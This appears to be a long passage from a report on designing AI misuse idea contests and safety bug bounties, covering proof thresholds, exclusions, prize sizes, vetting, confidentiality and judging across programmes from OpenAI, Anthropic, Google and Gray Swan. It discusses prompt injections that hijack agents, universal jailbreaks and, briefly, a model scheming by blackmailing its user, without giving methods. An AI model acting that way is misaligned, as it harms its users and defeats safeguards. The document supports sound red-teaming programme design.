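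An organiser could test this cheaply by randomly showing half the visitors a call with an example and the other half a call without one. Suppose 300 people enter, 150 from each group, and 70% of one group write about persuasion against 50% of the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand contests. A gap of five percentage points would be too small to tell from chance. Entrants who compare notes online would make the result less clear, but it would still be better evidence than anyone has now.

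Without such a test, the safest course in an idea contest is to print no example or to print several from unrelated fields. An organiser could also print a familiar idea and say it would not win.

When a bounty has a fixed scope, however, the organiser wants people to stay close to the list. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends publishing many examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons and reward amounts. This would save researchers from spending weeks on flaws that don't qualify, and let them see whether the company pays fairly.

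Other people's entries can have the same effect as a printed example. In a 2026 research contest unrelated to misuse, many submissions were small changes to the leading ones, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*. This helped good ideas spread and improve, but it also created noise. An organizer who wants independent ideas should therefore keep entries private until the deadline.

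### How much proof to require

Entrants in an idea contest support their ideas mostly by argument, giving a full threat model, a plausible motive and a case for uplift. Requiring a working demonstration would shut out many of the most serious ideas, such as setting off a bank run. If every entry describes something one person can do with a laptop in an afternoon, the organiser has probably asked for too much proof.

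Bounties need a stricter standard, because the organiser pays for each valid report and someone has to reproduce it. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent, but only if the hijacking works at least 50% of the time. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* adds that researchers may attack only test accounts they own.

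The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls the 50% bar far too high, and a simple calculation supports this for this kind of attack. If a hijacking works only 5% of the time, but the attacker can email 10,000 people whose agents read their mail, about 500 of them will become victims. Yet the person who found the attack would have no clear claim to a reward.

The essay's own example, of terrorists who need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon, is weaker. OpenAI applies the 50% threshold to hijacked agents and leaked data and excludes jailbreaks from the programme, so a lower threshold would not make that case eligible. According to the terms quoted in the essay, OpenAI also accepts high-impact "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. It's unclear how OpenAI reconciles this with the 50% requirement.

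The main argument for requiring a high success rate is that less reliable attacks take longer to check. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it four times has a 94% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. If it works 10% of the time, the reviewer needs 22 tries for a 90% chance. That is tedious but feasible, especially if software repeats the attack automatically. A better rule might be to have entrants report how many times they tried and how often they succeeded, and to set a lower minimum success rate for attacks that could reach many victims.

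### What to exclude

Exclusions may affect submissions more than any other part of the rules. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers three broad areas: agents that do harmful things, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around its account restrictions, such as bans. Researchers therefore have little reason to submit a description of how someone could use ChatGPT to start a bank run, however good the idea is.

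OpenAI also excludes general ways around its content rules if they have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Its examples are jailbreaks that make a model speak rudely or return information that anyone can find with a search engine. It considers flaws outside the listed areas case by case, but they must still meet the remediation requirement described earlier.

Judging by their titles, very few of the nine published winners of the Preparedness Challenge would qualify under these rules. The entry on prompt injection comes closest, provided the attack makes an agent cause harm or leak data. The others describe what a malicious person could do with AI, and most have no obvious discrete fix that OpenAI could make. OpenAI's 2023 contest and 2026 bounty therefore collect almost entirely different kinds of submissions, although OpenAI asks the public about misuse in both.

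Google draws similar lines. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the October 2025 rules exclude jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. They cover attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data or steal a model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it work. But Google does reward prompt injection when the planted instructions cause an AI system to take a clearly harmful action, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay. Google seems to care about what an attack achieves, and won't pay for odd text alone.

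An older set of Google rules is more useful to someone writing an idea contest. Google (2023) excluded anything harmful that people could already do with other tools, which is a test of uplift, and any issue it already knew about, which is a test of novelty. A single fraudulent refund letter would fail the uplift test, but a thousand varied ones might pass. Entrants can't check for themselves whether the organizer already knows about an issue, which was also a problem in the gpt-oss-20b contest.

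The Effective Altruism Forum essay argues that the scopes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are too narrow. It says every developer should pay at least for reports of a model substantially helping with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for reports of harmful scheming by a model, such as blackmailing its user. More broadly, it says almost any flaw that could cause substantial harm should qualify unless the user is plainly to blame. Even if the developer can't fix a flaw straight away, knowing about it could help the developer train the next model or lead it to suspend the current one.

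The companies exclude such flaws mainly because they consider a bug bounty the wrong tool for them. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the goal is to reward "bug fixes" and that it cannot pay for general product improvements. Google told SecurityWeek that it doesn't think a vulnerability programme is "the right format for addressing content-related issues". It asks people to report such issues through its products, where a report can include the model, the context and other technical details that engineers need.

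This is a decent reason to keep jailbreaks out of a particular programme, but a poor reason never to pay for them. OpenAI pays for some in private campaigns on biological risks, even though these flaws rarely have a quick fix. The gap is in subjects that have no campaign of their own. According to the essay, Anthropic's programme has narrowed. In August 2024 the company offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks that covered cybersecurity as well as weapons, and it now offers up to $35,000 for jailbreaks tested on biological questions. Someone who finds a reliable way to get help with fraud or hacking may have nowhere to submit it for a reward.

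An organiser with few staff still has good reasons to exclude a lot. Without exclusions, reviewers may spend their first week reading minor complaints, such as reports of chatbots being rude. But each excluded subject should be listed with an address where people can send reports about it, and someone should count the reports that arrive. If serious ones keep arriving, the scope is too narrow.

### How large a prize

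Turnout at three contests that OpenAI has run was far from what a rule of thumb in Levermore's report would predict. The rule is that bug bounties attract about one participant for every $50 of prize money.

| Contest | Prize pool | Participants the rule predicts | Entries received | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Feedback Contest, 2022 | $10,000 in credits | 200 | 1,500 | About $7 |
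| Preparedness Challenge, 2023 | Up to $250,000 in credits | 5,000 | Hundreds | About $280 to $1,250 |
| gpt-oss-20b Red-Teaming Challenge, 2025 | $500,000 | 10,000 | More than 600 | At most about $830 |

The range for the Preparedness Challenge assumes that "hundreds" means between 200 and 900. The smallest prize pool drew the most entries. The rule predicted far too few entries for the ChatGPT contest and about sixteen times too many for gpt-oss-20b, so no single correction would fix it.

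Part of the trouble with Levermore's figure is that it counts registrations, which are a poor guide to how many people will finish an entry. It comes from HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for many companies, and divides the money paid out in a year by the number of registered accounts. In 2021 that was $57 million and a million accounts, or $57 each, but in 2018 it was $142. Rethink Priorities notes that less than 1% of accounts had ever earned a cash prize, or fewer than 10,000 out of a million. HackerOne had paid out more than $230 million by 2022, so the average winner had received over $23,000.

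The three contests most likely differed because of the effort they required. Entrants to the ChatGPT contest gave feedback on a chatbot that people were already playing with. The Preparedness Challenge required several written answers and allowed a three-page document. The gpt-oss-20b contest required entrants to find a new flaw and supply the means to reproduce it, which could easily take weeks.

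Payment in credits probably discouraged some people, but it can't be the main cause, because the ChatGPT contest also paid in credits and beat the prediction more than sevenfold.

Teams explain some of the shortfall for gpt-oss-20b, because one entry could represent several people. But the average entry would have needed nearly seventeen people to reach 10,000 participants. Three contests are too few to separate any of these causes from publicity or timing.

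The prize money per entry is an entrant's average return. If a gpt-oss-20b entry took 40 hours, the average of $830 would come to about $21 an hour, before teammates split it, and most entrants got nothing. Nils Durner, who took part, remarked on how many people entered despite the slim odds. Many of them must have had other motives. HackerOne has repeatedly found in surveys that its users care more about learning new skills than about money, and Levermore recommends offering leaderboards, feedback, community events and job opportunities alongside the prizes.

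Specialists with well-paid work may need larger rewards. Google received a little over 70 reports at its invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 and paid more than $400,000 in rewards, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. That is an average of roughly $5,700 a report, several times what the gpt-oss-20b contest paid per entry.

The reward also has to compete with other bounties, including the organiser's own. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives a top reward of $7,500 for the Safety Bug Bounty, with the amount at OpenAI's discretion. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its separate programme for conventional security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an exceptional finding in that programme can now earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. Someone who is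 good at both kinds of work therefore has a financial reason to look for security flaws first.

Organisers can use bonuses to encourage particular qualities. OpenAI's security programme multiplies the basic reward for a high-quality report. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google's top AI reward of $20,000 can rise to $30,000 with bonuses for quality and novelty. A novelty bonus seems especially suitable for an idea contest, because the organiser can pay a modest amount for a good account of a known threat and save the large sums for something new.

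The number and size of prizes should depend on the challenge's purpose. A few large prizes suit a search for rare, excellent ideas, while many small ones suit a collection of examples. If the criteria are open-ended and easy to meet, large prizes are risky unless the organiser caps the total payout, because too many people may qualify.

Reading the entries costs money too. OpenAI's staff spent about two days writing the criteria for the ChatGPT Feedback Contest and a few more days judging. If "a few" means three eight-hour days, each of the 1,500 entries got slightly less than a minute. Spending half an hour on each of 600 entries would take one person 300 hours, or seven and a half weeks.

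These figures probably understate how many entries a similar prize would attract now. The vast majority of entrants in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest mentioned using coding agents, which made it much easier to take part. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google has already changed what it pays for flaws in Android and Chrome as AI tools have sped up the search for bugs. A written misuse idea is even easier to produce with AI than a working program, so anyone offering $25,000 for three pages of text should expect a great many entries. A limit on entries per person would help, as would asking for something a chatbot can't easily supply, such as first-hand knowledge of how a hospital orders its drugs.

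## Screening entrants and keeping entries confidential

### What an entrant can take away

Screening entrants to a pure idea contest protects very little, because the entrants supply the knowledge. For example, someone who knows how a hospital orders its drugs may be a pharmacist or a thief, but a thief who enters gives the organiser a plan and gets little information back.

Winning would give the thief prize money and a sign that expert judges found the plan plausible. But an organiser can check the identities of ten winners before paying them, which is much less work than checking a thousand entrants before they write anything.

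A bounty is riskier if the organiser hands out something an attacker would want, such as access to an unreleased model or to one without its usual safeguards. The test questions may also be useful to an attacker, since a list of what a developer most wants its model to refuse reveals what its experts find dangerous. If entrants can see each other's successful attacks, a malicious entrant can collect jailbreaks without finding any.

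Giving testers extra tools increases the risk further. Rethink Priorities considered letting trusted testers see a model's internal activity or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. A tester who can fine-tune a model may be able to remove its safeguards entirely.

### OpenAI's biological bounties

OpenAI's first private bounty on biological risk covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. According to *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI wanted people with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants sent their name, affiliation, a brief summary of their track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers".

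The reward was $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts. Admitted entrants needed an existing ChatGPT account and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to keep all prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications secret.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (September 2025) had nearly identical terms. It added only the condition that the winning prompt had to work "without prompting moderation", which presumably means without setting off OpenAI's content checks.

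OpenAI made more changes in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (April 2026), which covered the model only inside the desktop version of Codex, the company's coding tool. The program had five questions, all biological, and no listed prize for using several prompts. The top reward stayed at $25,000. Applicants who missed the first cohort could get into a later one without reapplying.

The application also no longer asked for a 150-word plan. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that applicants gave only their name, affiliation and experience. This makes applying quicker, and rejected applicants no longer disclose an attack idea without getting anything in return. But the change is worse for newcomers, because the plan was the only part of the form they could do well on without an established career.

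The timetables suggest that OpenAI's checks on new applicants were fairly light. Applications closed on the day testing began for the ChatGPT agent bounty, and the day before testing began for the GPT-5 bounty. For GPT-5.5, testing began five days after applications opened. OpenAI accepted people on a rolling basis, so some may have waited longer, but a few days is little time to vet an unknown biologist. OpenAI's announcements don't describe the checks or give the number of people it turned away.

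In July 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended later that month, which left GPT-5.6 as the only model in scope. Applicants still give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. OpenAI doesn't appear to have changed these terms since. Pogorelec reported increases in November, but they were for the company's security bounty.

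A standing programme makes vetting harder because a single decision about a person can carry over to later, more capable models. OpenAI, for example, told people who had applied for the GPT-5.5 bounty that they didn't need to reapply. Levermore recommends reviewing every year how much access it is safe to give bounty hunters. An organiser could repeat its checks on people at the same time.

OpenAI had already released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 when it opened the bounties for them, so a malicious person could attack either one without applying. Applicants who passed OpenAI's vetting also got the test questions, a chance of a reward and presumably some tolerance for behaviour that would otherwise get an account closed. In these programmes the NDA probably does more good than the vetting, because it discourages anyone who finds a working jailbreak from sharing it while the model is in use.

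### Anthropic's bounties

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an invitation-only bounty on its public models before August 2024. It then extended the programme to safeguards it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* encouraged applications from experienced AI security researchers and from people who had shown they could find jailbreaks. Applications were due by August 16, and Anthropic planned to reply in the autumn. This gave it weeks to review them, compared with the days OpenAI later allowed.

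Anthropic said it limited entry because of workload. It wanted to refine its processes and give people timely feedback, and it gave the same reason in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). An organiser whose only problem is a shortage of reviewers doesn't need to ask about affiliations. They could admit people by lottery, or in the order they applied, and would probably get a more varied group.

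For its May 2025 bounty, Anthropic brought back researchers from the previous year and took applications from new ones. Participants tested unreleased classifiers (filters that look for dangerous content) on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A malicious tester would have gained time to practise against a safeguard before Anthropic used it, which is useful to an attacker but much less useful than a model with no safeguard. The programme ended on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

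*Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed safety targets, describes a bounty that rewards "anyone who can identify jailbreak techniques of concern". In practice, people need an invitation or a successful application, relevant past experience and a signed NDA, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*.

| Programme | Who could get in | What applicants sent | Top reward | NDA |
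|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | AI security researchers and experienced jailbreakers | Application form | $15,000 | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Experienced red-teamers and jailbreakers | Application form | $25,000 | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | People experienced in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk | Name, affiliation, track record, 150-word plan | $25,000 | Yes |
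| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | Same as for ChatGPT agent | Same as for ChatGPT agent | $25,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | People experienced in AI red-teaming, security or biosecurity | Name, affiliation, experience | $25,000 | Yes |
| OpenAI, standing programme, July 2026 | Approved applicants; no field specified | Name, affiliation, experience | $50,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic, 2026 | People with relevant past experience | Application, unless invited | $35,000 | Yes |

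Anthropic checks users more closely when it gives them more access. Before letting some users work with models whose output the classifiers don't restrict, it examines whether the user's organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policies, and how well it protects information. The last check matters because an honest tester with a badly secured laptop can leak as much as a dishonest one. OpenAI's short application form has no question about how well applicants protect information.

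### Gray Swan's public and private arenas

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that every model on the company's public Arena has its guardrails in place. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI developers, sometimes using models without guardrails. Participants in the private arenas go through vetting and sign NDAs. The public competition that opened in October 2026 had $300,000 in prizes. Kahn gives no figures for private rewards.

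Gray Swan still takes precautions in its public competitions, because an AI agent under attack may do things that nobody planned. It builds simulated environments, tries to break out of them with the help of other firms, and monitors the agents. A human participant must direct each agent under test. Anyone caught ignoring a misbehaving agent is barred from that competition and future ones. These rules restrict what participants do during a competition, which is often more useful than predicting who will behave badly.

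The top performer on the original Arena, which opened in September 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. On an application form like OpenAI's, this person could have listed a profession but perhaps no experience in red-teaming, security or biology. The case shows that people can have a talent for jailbreaking that such a form wouldn't reveal, but one case can't show how often screening excludes them.

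Fredrikson thinks the work has become more technical since then, because attacking an agent takes more setup than fooling a chatbot. He also thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. About 15,000 people joined the community around the first Arena, and he said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them. If capable people are getting scarcer, organisers lose more each time they turn one away.

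Gray Swan lets people earn access through their performance. Its new Arena offers beginner challenges and shareable certificates, and top performers may be invited to test real systems. A malicious person could also earn an invitation, but only after months of good work observed by the organiser. That seems a better check than an affiliation, which mainly shows that someone is employed.

### What vetting costs

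Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bounty, one of them is malicious, and vetting rejects 80% of honest applicants and 90% of malicious ones. The organiser would turn away about 799 honest people to reduce the chance of admitting the malicious one to 10%.

Most of this seemingly large improvement over admitting everybody comes from having fewer people, as a comparison with a lottery for 200 places shows.

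| How the organiser admits people | Honest people admitted | Chance of admitting the malicious applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets in | 999 | 100% |
| Lottery for 200 places | About 200 | 20% |
| Vetting | About 200 | 10% |

Cutting 999 honest testers to 200 by lottery removes 80 percentage points of risk, and choosing the 200 by vetting instead removes only another 10. Vetting is worth doing if an organiser has room for only 200 people anyway, because it loses almost no additional honest testers. If the organiser could handle all 1,000, limiting entry to 200 loses four-fifths of the honest testers.

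Whether vetting is worthwhile depends on how much additional harm the malicious person could do if admitted. If each honest tester's findings are worth $100 to the organiser, turning away 799 of them costs about $80,000. Since vetting keeps the malicious person out 90% of the time, it pays for itself if admitting them would cause more than about $89,000 of additional harm.

An unguarded model that could help someone make a biological weapon is far above that line. A pure idea contest is almost certainly below it, because a malicious entrant gains so little. Bounties on models that are already public are somewhere in between, and which side of the line they fall on probably depends on how sensitive the test questions are.

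The 90% figure may be too high. Vetting by experience favours people who know biology or security, who could also do the most harm with a jailbreak. A skilled attacker with a good job would pass easily. If malicious applicants are rarer than one in a thousand, the organiser rejects even more honest applicants for each malicious one it keeps out.

A headcount also doesn't show how much variety is lost. If vetting selects the best testers, losing the other 799 matters less than it seems, because many would have sent in the same few attacks. But if it selects people with conventional careers, the organiser may keep 200 testers who all think alike. That would be much worse for an idea contest, where an entry's value often comes from knowing an unusual trade.

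Bounties with a fixed target may now need fewer entrants. Anthropic (2026) reports that an automated system matched or beat the best human submission in every comparison with Anthropic's recent biological bounties. The system worked on questions that Anthropic had already written, so this result does not weaken the case for admitting many people to a contest for new kinds of harm.

Organisers can also reduce the work of vetting by doing it in stages. The Effective Altruism Forum essay suggests a test environment with no sensitive information, so that newcomers wouldn't need to sign an NDA. They would try out their methods there and explain how their strategy changed as they went, and a language model could grade the attempts to save staff time. Those who did well could then join the private programme even if they had no relevant job or past prizes.

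Such an environment would need test questions that are safe to show to anyone, and Anthropic was willing to publish at least one. According to the same essay, its public form for reporting jailbreaks in May 2025 included a specific question about biological weapons that a jailbreak had to get the model to answer.

### How to receive, store and read entries

In the Preparedness Challenge, entrants gave OpenAI a link to a PDF. The file stays on storage that the entrant controls, so anyone who obtains the link may be able to open it, and the entrant may be able to edit it after the deadline. It is safer for entrants to upload the document to a system that the organiser controls and that records when they submit it.

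OpenAI's later biological bounties use a dedicated platform, which people can enter only after OpenAI accepts them. Anthropic runs its bounties through HackerOne. An outside platform saves the organiser from building its own, but another firm's staff may be able to see the reports. Entrants should know this before they send anything.

Organisers should let fewer people read each entry than most naturally would. Suppose ten judges share 600 entries. If every judge reads every entry, one careless judge can leak all 600. Assigning two judges to each entry and dividing the work evenly reduces that to 120. It also saves the judges a great deal of time, but makes duplicate entries harder to spot.

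Each entry can include a 100-word summary that leaves out the method. Everyone can read the summary, but only the two people assigned to the entry can read the full document. The rules should tell entrants what to leave out of the summary, because otherwise some will put the most dangerous detail in the first line to impress the judges.

When entrants appeal, more people read their entries. In the 2025 agent challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, the institute's staff reviewed every appeal by hand. Government reviewers are a reasonable choice for disputed attacks, since some of them already handle sensitive material. But organisers who plan to use them should say so in the rules, because some entrants will not want a government to have their names.

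Organizers also have to decide how long to keep rejected entries. Deleting them removes the risk of a leak, but then no one can check years later whether the judges rejected a correct prediction. A decent compromise is to keep summaries where staff can use them and put the full entries in encrypted storage that two or three named people can open.

### Who warns the hospital

An entry may describe a weakness that only somebody outside the contest can fix, such as a way to use a chatbot to place false drug orders at a hospital.

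The NDA in OpenAI's biological bounties covers all findings and communications, so a tester who discovered something of concern to a third party would need OpenAI's permission to warn that party. An organiser that restricts entrants in this way should take on the duty to give such warnings itself.

Before the contest opens, the organiser should name one person to be responsible for warnings. When judges find an entry that affects an outsider, this person has an expert confirm it, works out who can act on it, and sends them the method privately. The warning should not name the entrant unless they agree. If the organiser hasn't sent the warning within, say, 30 days, the rules should let the entrant send it privately.

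Sometimes the third party is a rival AI company. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model may also work on another's, but a tester bound by a broad NDA can't pass it on. Rethink Priorities advises organisers to share what they learn about AI risks with leading developers. Companies may be reluctant to tell competitors about their own failures, so it is better to agree on sharing before any are found.

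### What organisers and entrants may publish

Under a November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) assigns identifiers to security flaws that outsiders report, publishes records of them in CVE (a public catalogue of software flaws), and aims to credit the people who found them. Testers in its biological bounty, by contrast, agree to keep everything secret.

Some of this difference is justified. After a developer blocks one jailbreak, a small variation may still work, so a description of the original may stay useful to attackers for much longer than a description of a repaired software flaw.

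But OpenAI's NDA covers more than methods. A tester who spends two weeks on the ten questions and fails can't tell anyone that the safeguard held, even though this would reassure the public without helping attackers. The agreement also makes it harder for newcomers to build a career, because they need experience to get into such programmes and then may have trouble proving that they gained any there. Gray Swan's certificates avoid this problem by showing that a person has a skill without revealing how they used it.

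Levermore worried mainly that secrecy would hide warnings from the public. Some people explore the failures of AI models for fun and post what they find. A bounty that pays them to keep quiet gives the developer more information but leaves everyone else with less. Levermore thought vivid examples of AI systems going wrong could persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously, and a private bounty may keep those examples from being published.

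How much this matters depends on the finding. A legislator can understand the risk from a biological jailbreak without seeing a working one, by knowing that it exists, how long it took to find and whether the developer has blocked it. If a chatbot helped someone plan a fraud, people may need to see the conversation to be persuaded, and publishing it may add little to what criminals already know.

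An organiser can publish results without methods, as at least one has done for a test about weapons. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* covers a week-long challenge in February 2025 with eight levels, each based on a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. HackerOne reported that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, that four teams earned $55,000 between them, and that one team passed every level with a universal jailbreak. These results give the public a clear warning but would not help anyone repeat the attack.

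Levermore recommended announcing a disclosure policy in advance. Under the report's two programme models open to the public, organisers would by default publish every submission they consider safe. Only the trusted-tester model allows complete non-disclosure. This seems about right, although organisers have a lot of discretion over what counts as "safe". The rules should specify who decides and by what date, because otherwise a company could delay the decision indefinitely.

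Secrecy can't last forever, because someone else may find the same jailbreak and post it. Anthropic evidently expects this, since it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. In May 2025 it also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media and similar places. Once a method is public, an NDA silences only the person who reported it responsibly. A fair agreement would therefore end when somebody else makes the information public.

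Contest rules often cover only winners. One entrant in OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge posted their entry on GitHub. According to its public description, the entry is a proof of concept for misusing current AI models to influence public opinion, and an appeal for defences to protect political systems.

This publication probably did little harm. Most entrants to the challenge had written about persuasion, so the general idea was hardly secret, and OpenAI had promised to publish novel entries. The project also lets outsiders see what somebody submitted, which is rare. Publishing an entry on how to interfere with aircraft could do much more harm, and an organiser who hasn't told losing entrants what they may do with their entries will have no say in whether they publish them.

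A permanent demand for silence is hard to justify when entrants received nothing. A more reasonable rule would ask all entrants to stay quiet until, say, 60 days after the results. In that time the organiser could ask an entrant to hold back particular details, and explain why. If it wants somebody to stay quiet for longer, it could pay them, even if their entry didn't win. Entrants had their ideas before the contest, and an organiser that claims to own those ideas will put off the experts who have the most to say.

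### Protecting people who test in good faith

A tester in a biological bounty has to send a model requests that would normally put a customer's account at risk. OpenAI requires testers to have a ChatGPT account before they apply, and that may be an account they also use for work. Its announcements contain no promise to leave testers' accounts alone. The agreement testers sign may well include one, but people decide whether to apply before they see it, so the promise belongs in the public rules.

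The permission should name the models and accounts that people may use, the dates, and the kinds of request they may send. Within those limits, the organiser should promise not to close accounts or bring legal claims. The organiser should also explain how it will handle honest mistakes. Suppose a tester who is allowed to attack one model accidentally sends the same prompts to another. If the rules treat this as an attack, a sensible tester will hide the mistake, and the organiser will have to investigate without knowing who sent the prompts.

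An organiser can give permission only for its own systems. An AI company can't authorise anyone to send false orders to a real hospital, and its promise not to sue doesn't stop a prosecutor or the hospital from taking legal action. Entrants who want to demonstrate this kind of misuse should use invented patients and a simulated ordering system, and the rules should disqualify anyone who tests on the public.

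Independent organisers also face legal risks because the contest uses another developer's model, and Rethink Priorities advises them to assess these risks. The simplest solution is to get the developer's written consent and publish it with the rules. Without that consent, the organiser would be paying people to break a contract that it has no power to waive.

Some people find flaws without joining a programme. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a public disclosure policy and a reporting form for security flaws alongside the company's bounties. But a person who sees a supposed jailbreak on social media can't tell whether it works without trying it, and trying it may break the terms of use. Developers who want such reports should promise not to punish someone who tries a method once or twice, stops as soon as it works, and reports it privately.

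## Judging entries for quality and novelty

An organiser with several hundred entries has to find the few that add to what it already knows. Staff can first remove incomplete entries, merge duplicates, and compare the rest with a list of known threats that they finalised before the call opened. A domain expert then checks whether the remaining ideas are feasible and how much uplift the AI system gives. The judges rank entries only after these checks.

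The quicker checks mostly come first. It takes minutes to see whether an entry is complete, but an expert may need a day to check one properly. At eight hours each, expert checks on 600 entries would take 4,800 hours.

### What goes wrong if a step is skipped

A complete entry contains a whole threat model. If staff pass incomplete entries to the judges, the judges will fill in the gaps themselves, probably more generously for people who write well. The example in OpenAI's 2023 call would have failed a check for completeness.

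Duplicate ideas distort uniqueness scores. Suppose each judge reads 120 of 600 entries and five entrants submit the same idea. A judge who reads one of the five has about a 41% chance of seeing none of the other four, and may well call the idea unique. One person should therefore use the short summaries to group similar entries before the judges start.

Merging similar entries can also destroy information. Nine entries may describe the same fraud while a tenth adds a step that makes it work, so the merged file should keep every distinct step. It should also record the number of entries merged, which shows how easily people come up with the idea.

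Without a list of known threats written before entries arrive, judges can't tell whether an idea is new or just new to them. A banker, for example, may be impressed by an old trick for stealing drugs from hospitals. Judges can also make the opposite mistake, because people who have read a good idea easily believe they knew it all along. The list should include threats that staff considered and dropped, with the reasons, so that an entrant who shows that a reason was wrong gets credit.

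Judges can also use the list to define the novelty score. An entry might get 1 if both the harm and the route are on the list, 3 if the harm is listed but the route is new, and 5 if the kind of harm is new. An entry that only applies an old attack to a new victim would get no more than 2.

Publishing the whole list could be hazardous, but an organiser can publish its hash, a short code computed from the file. Editing any word in the list changes the hash, so an outside auditor who sees the list later can confirm that nobody added or removed a winning idea after the deadline.

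Judges who don't consult an expert in the targeted field will reward plans that only sound feasible. An entry might describe how a chatbot could place thousands of false drug orders, but a hospital pharmacist might know that somebody checks every large order by telephone. Judges can also reject a plan that looks silly to an AI researcher but that a pharmacist has seen nearly work. The expert should also compare the AI system with the older tools named in the rules, since the AI may give the attacker no uplift even if the plan is feasible.

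### How adding up scores can bury a new idea

OpenAI graded entries to the Preparedness Challenge on rigour, uniqueness, scale and clarity. Suppose judges score each criterion out of 5 and add up the scores. The scores below are invented.

| Entry | Rigour | Uniqueness | Scale | Clarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished account of a familiar scheme | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Rough account of a new one | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

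The familiar scheme wins on rigour and clarity, although the organiser learns almost nothing from it. The organiser's own staff could add both qualities to the new idea in a few days, but they have no way to make the familiar scheme novel.

Giving uniqueness more weight fixes this case but can also reward absurd entries. If uniqueness counts double, the new scheme beats the polished entry by 19 to 16. But so does an absurd plan to end civilisation, which gets 17 by scoring 1 for rigour, 5 for uniqueness, 5 for scale and 1 for clarity.

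A minimum score works better. Judges first remove every entry that scores below 3 for novelty, which eliminates familiar schemes, or below 3 for rigour, which eliminates absurd ones. They then rank the rest on scale and uplift. Clarity can be pass or fail, since the judges only need to understand the idea.

A minimum lets one bad score eliminate a good entry. If each of two judges independently has a 20% chance of scoring a new idea too low, requiring both judges to pass it would lose 36% of new ideas. Requiring only one to pass it would lose 4%, but would send the experts more ideas that are already known.

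OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the judging criteria for the Preparedness Challenge, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a good new idea lost because of the weighting. It was more open about the ChatGPT Feedback Contest a year earlier. Rethink Priorities quotes three criteria for that contest, worth 33% each. Only one was about novel feedback on the system's risks, and it also rewarded feedback that simply helped OpenAI understand the system better.

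An organiser that also wants good accounts of known threats can give them a separate prize. OpenAI did something similar in Parameter Golf, its 2026 contest to train the best small language model within strict limits on size and time. One leaderboard ranked entries by performance, while a second track was for experimental approaches. OpenAI chose its three favourites in the experimental track for their technical interest, and they were not necessarily the best performers.

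### The OLMo contest at DEF CON

The DEF CON contest of August 2024 is the best-documented case of a panel judging open-ended reports. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes it from the panel's perspective. Participants tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a filter for harmful requests and answers. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The winning entry on legal advice led to a new warning in the model card.

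McGregor and colleagues don't say how many of the 200 reports were accepted, but based on the payments, at most about 110 earned a bounty. Bounties were $50 or $500. The participant who earned the most got $2,350, including two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus, so the other $350 would be seven $50 bounties. Everyone else shared $5,050, which is enough for 101 bounties of $50. Each additional $500 bounty would lower the maximum by nine.

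The organisers deliberately gave little guidance beyond asking whether the flaw was significant, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. The panel started with quick checks and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. It sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. The panel most often rejected reports for showing a single example of a known failure, when it wanted evidence of a systematic one.

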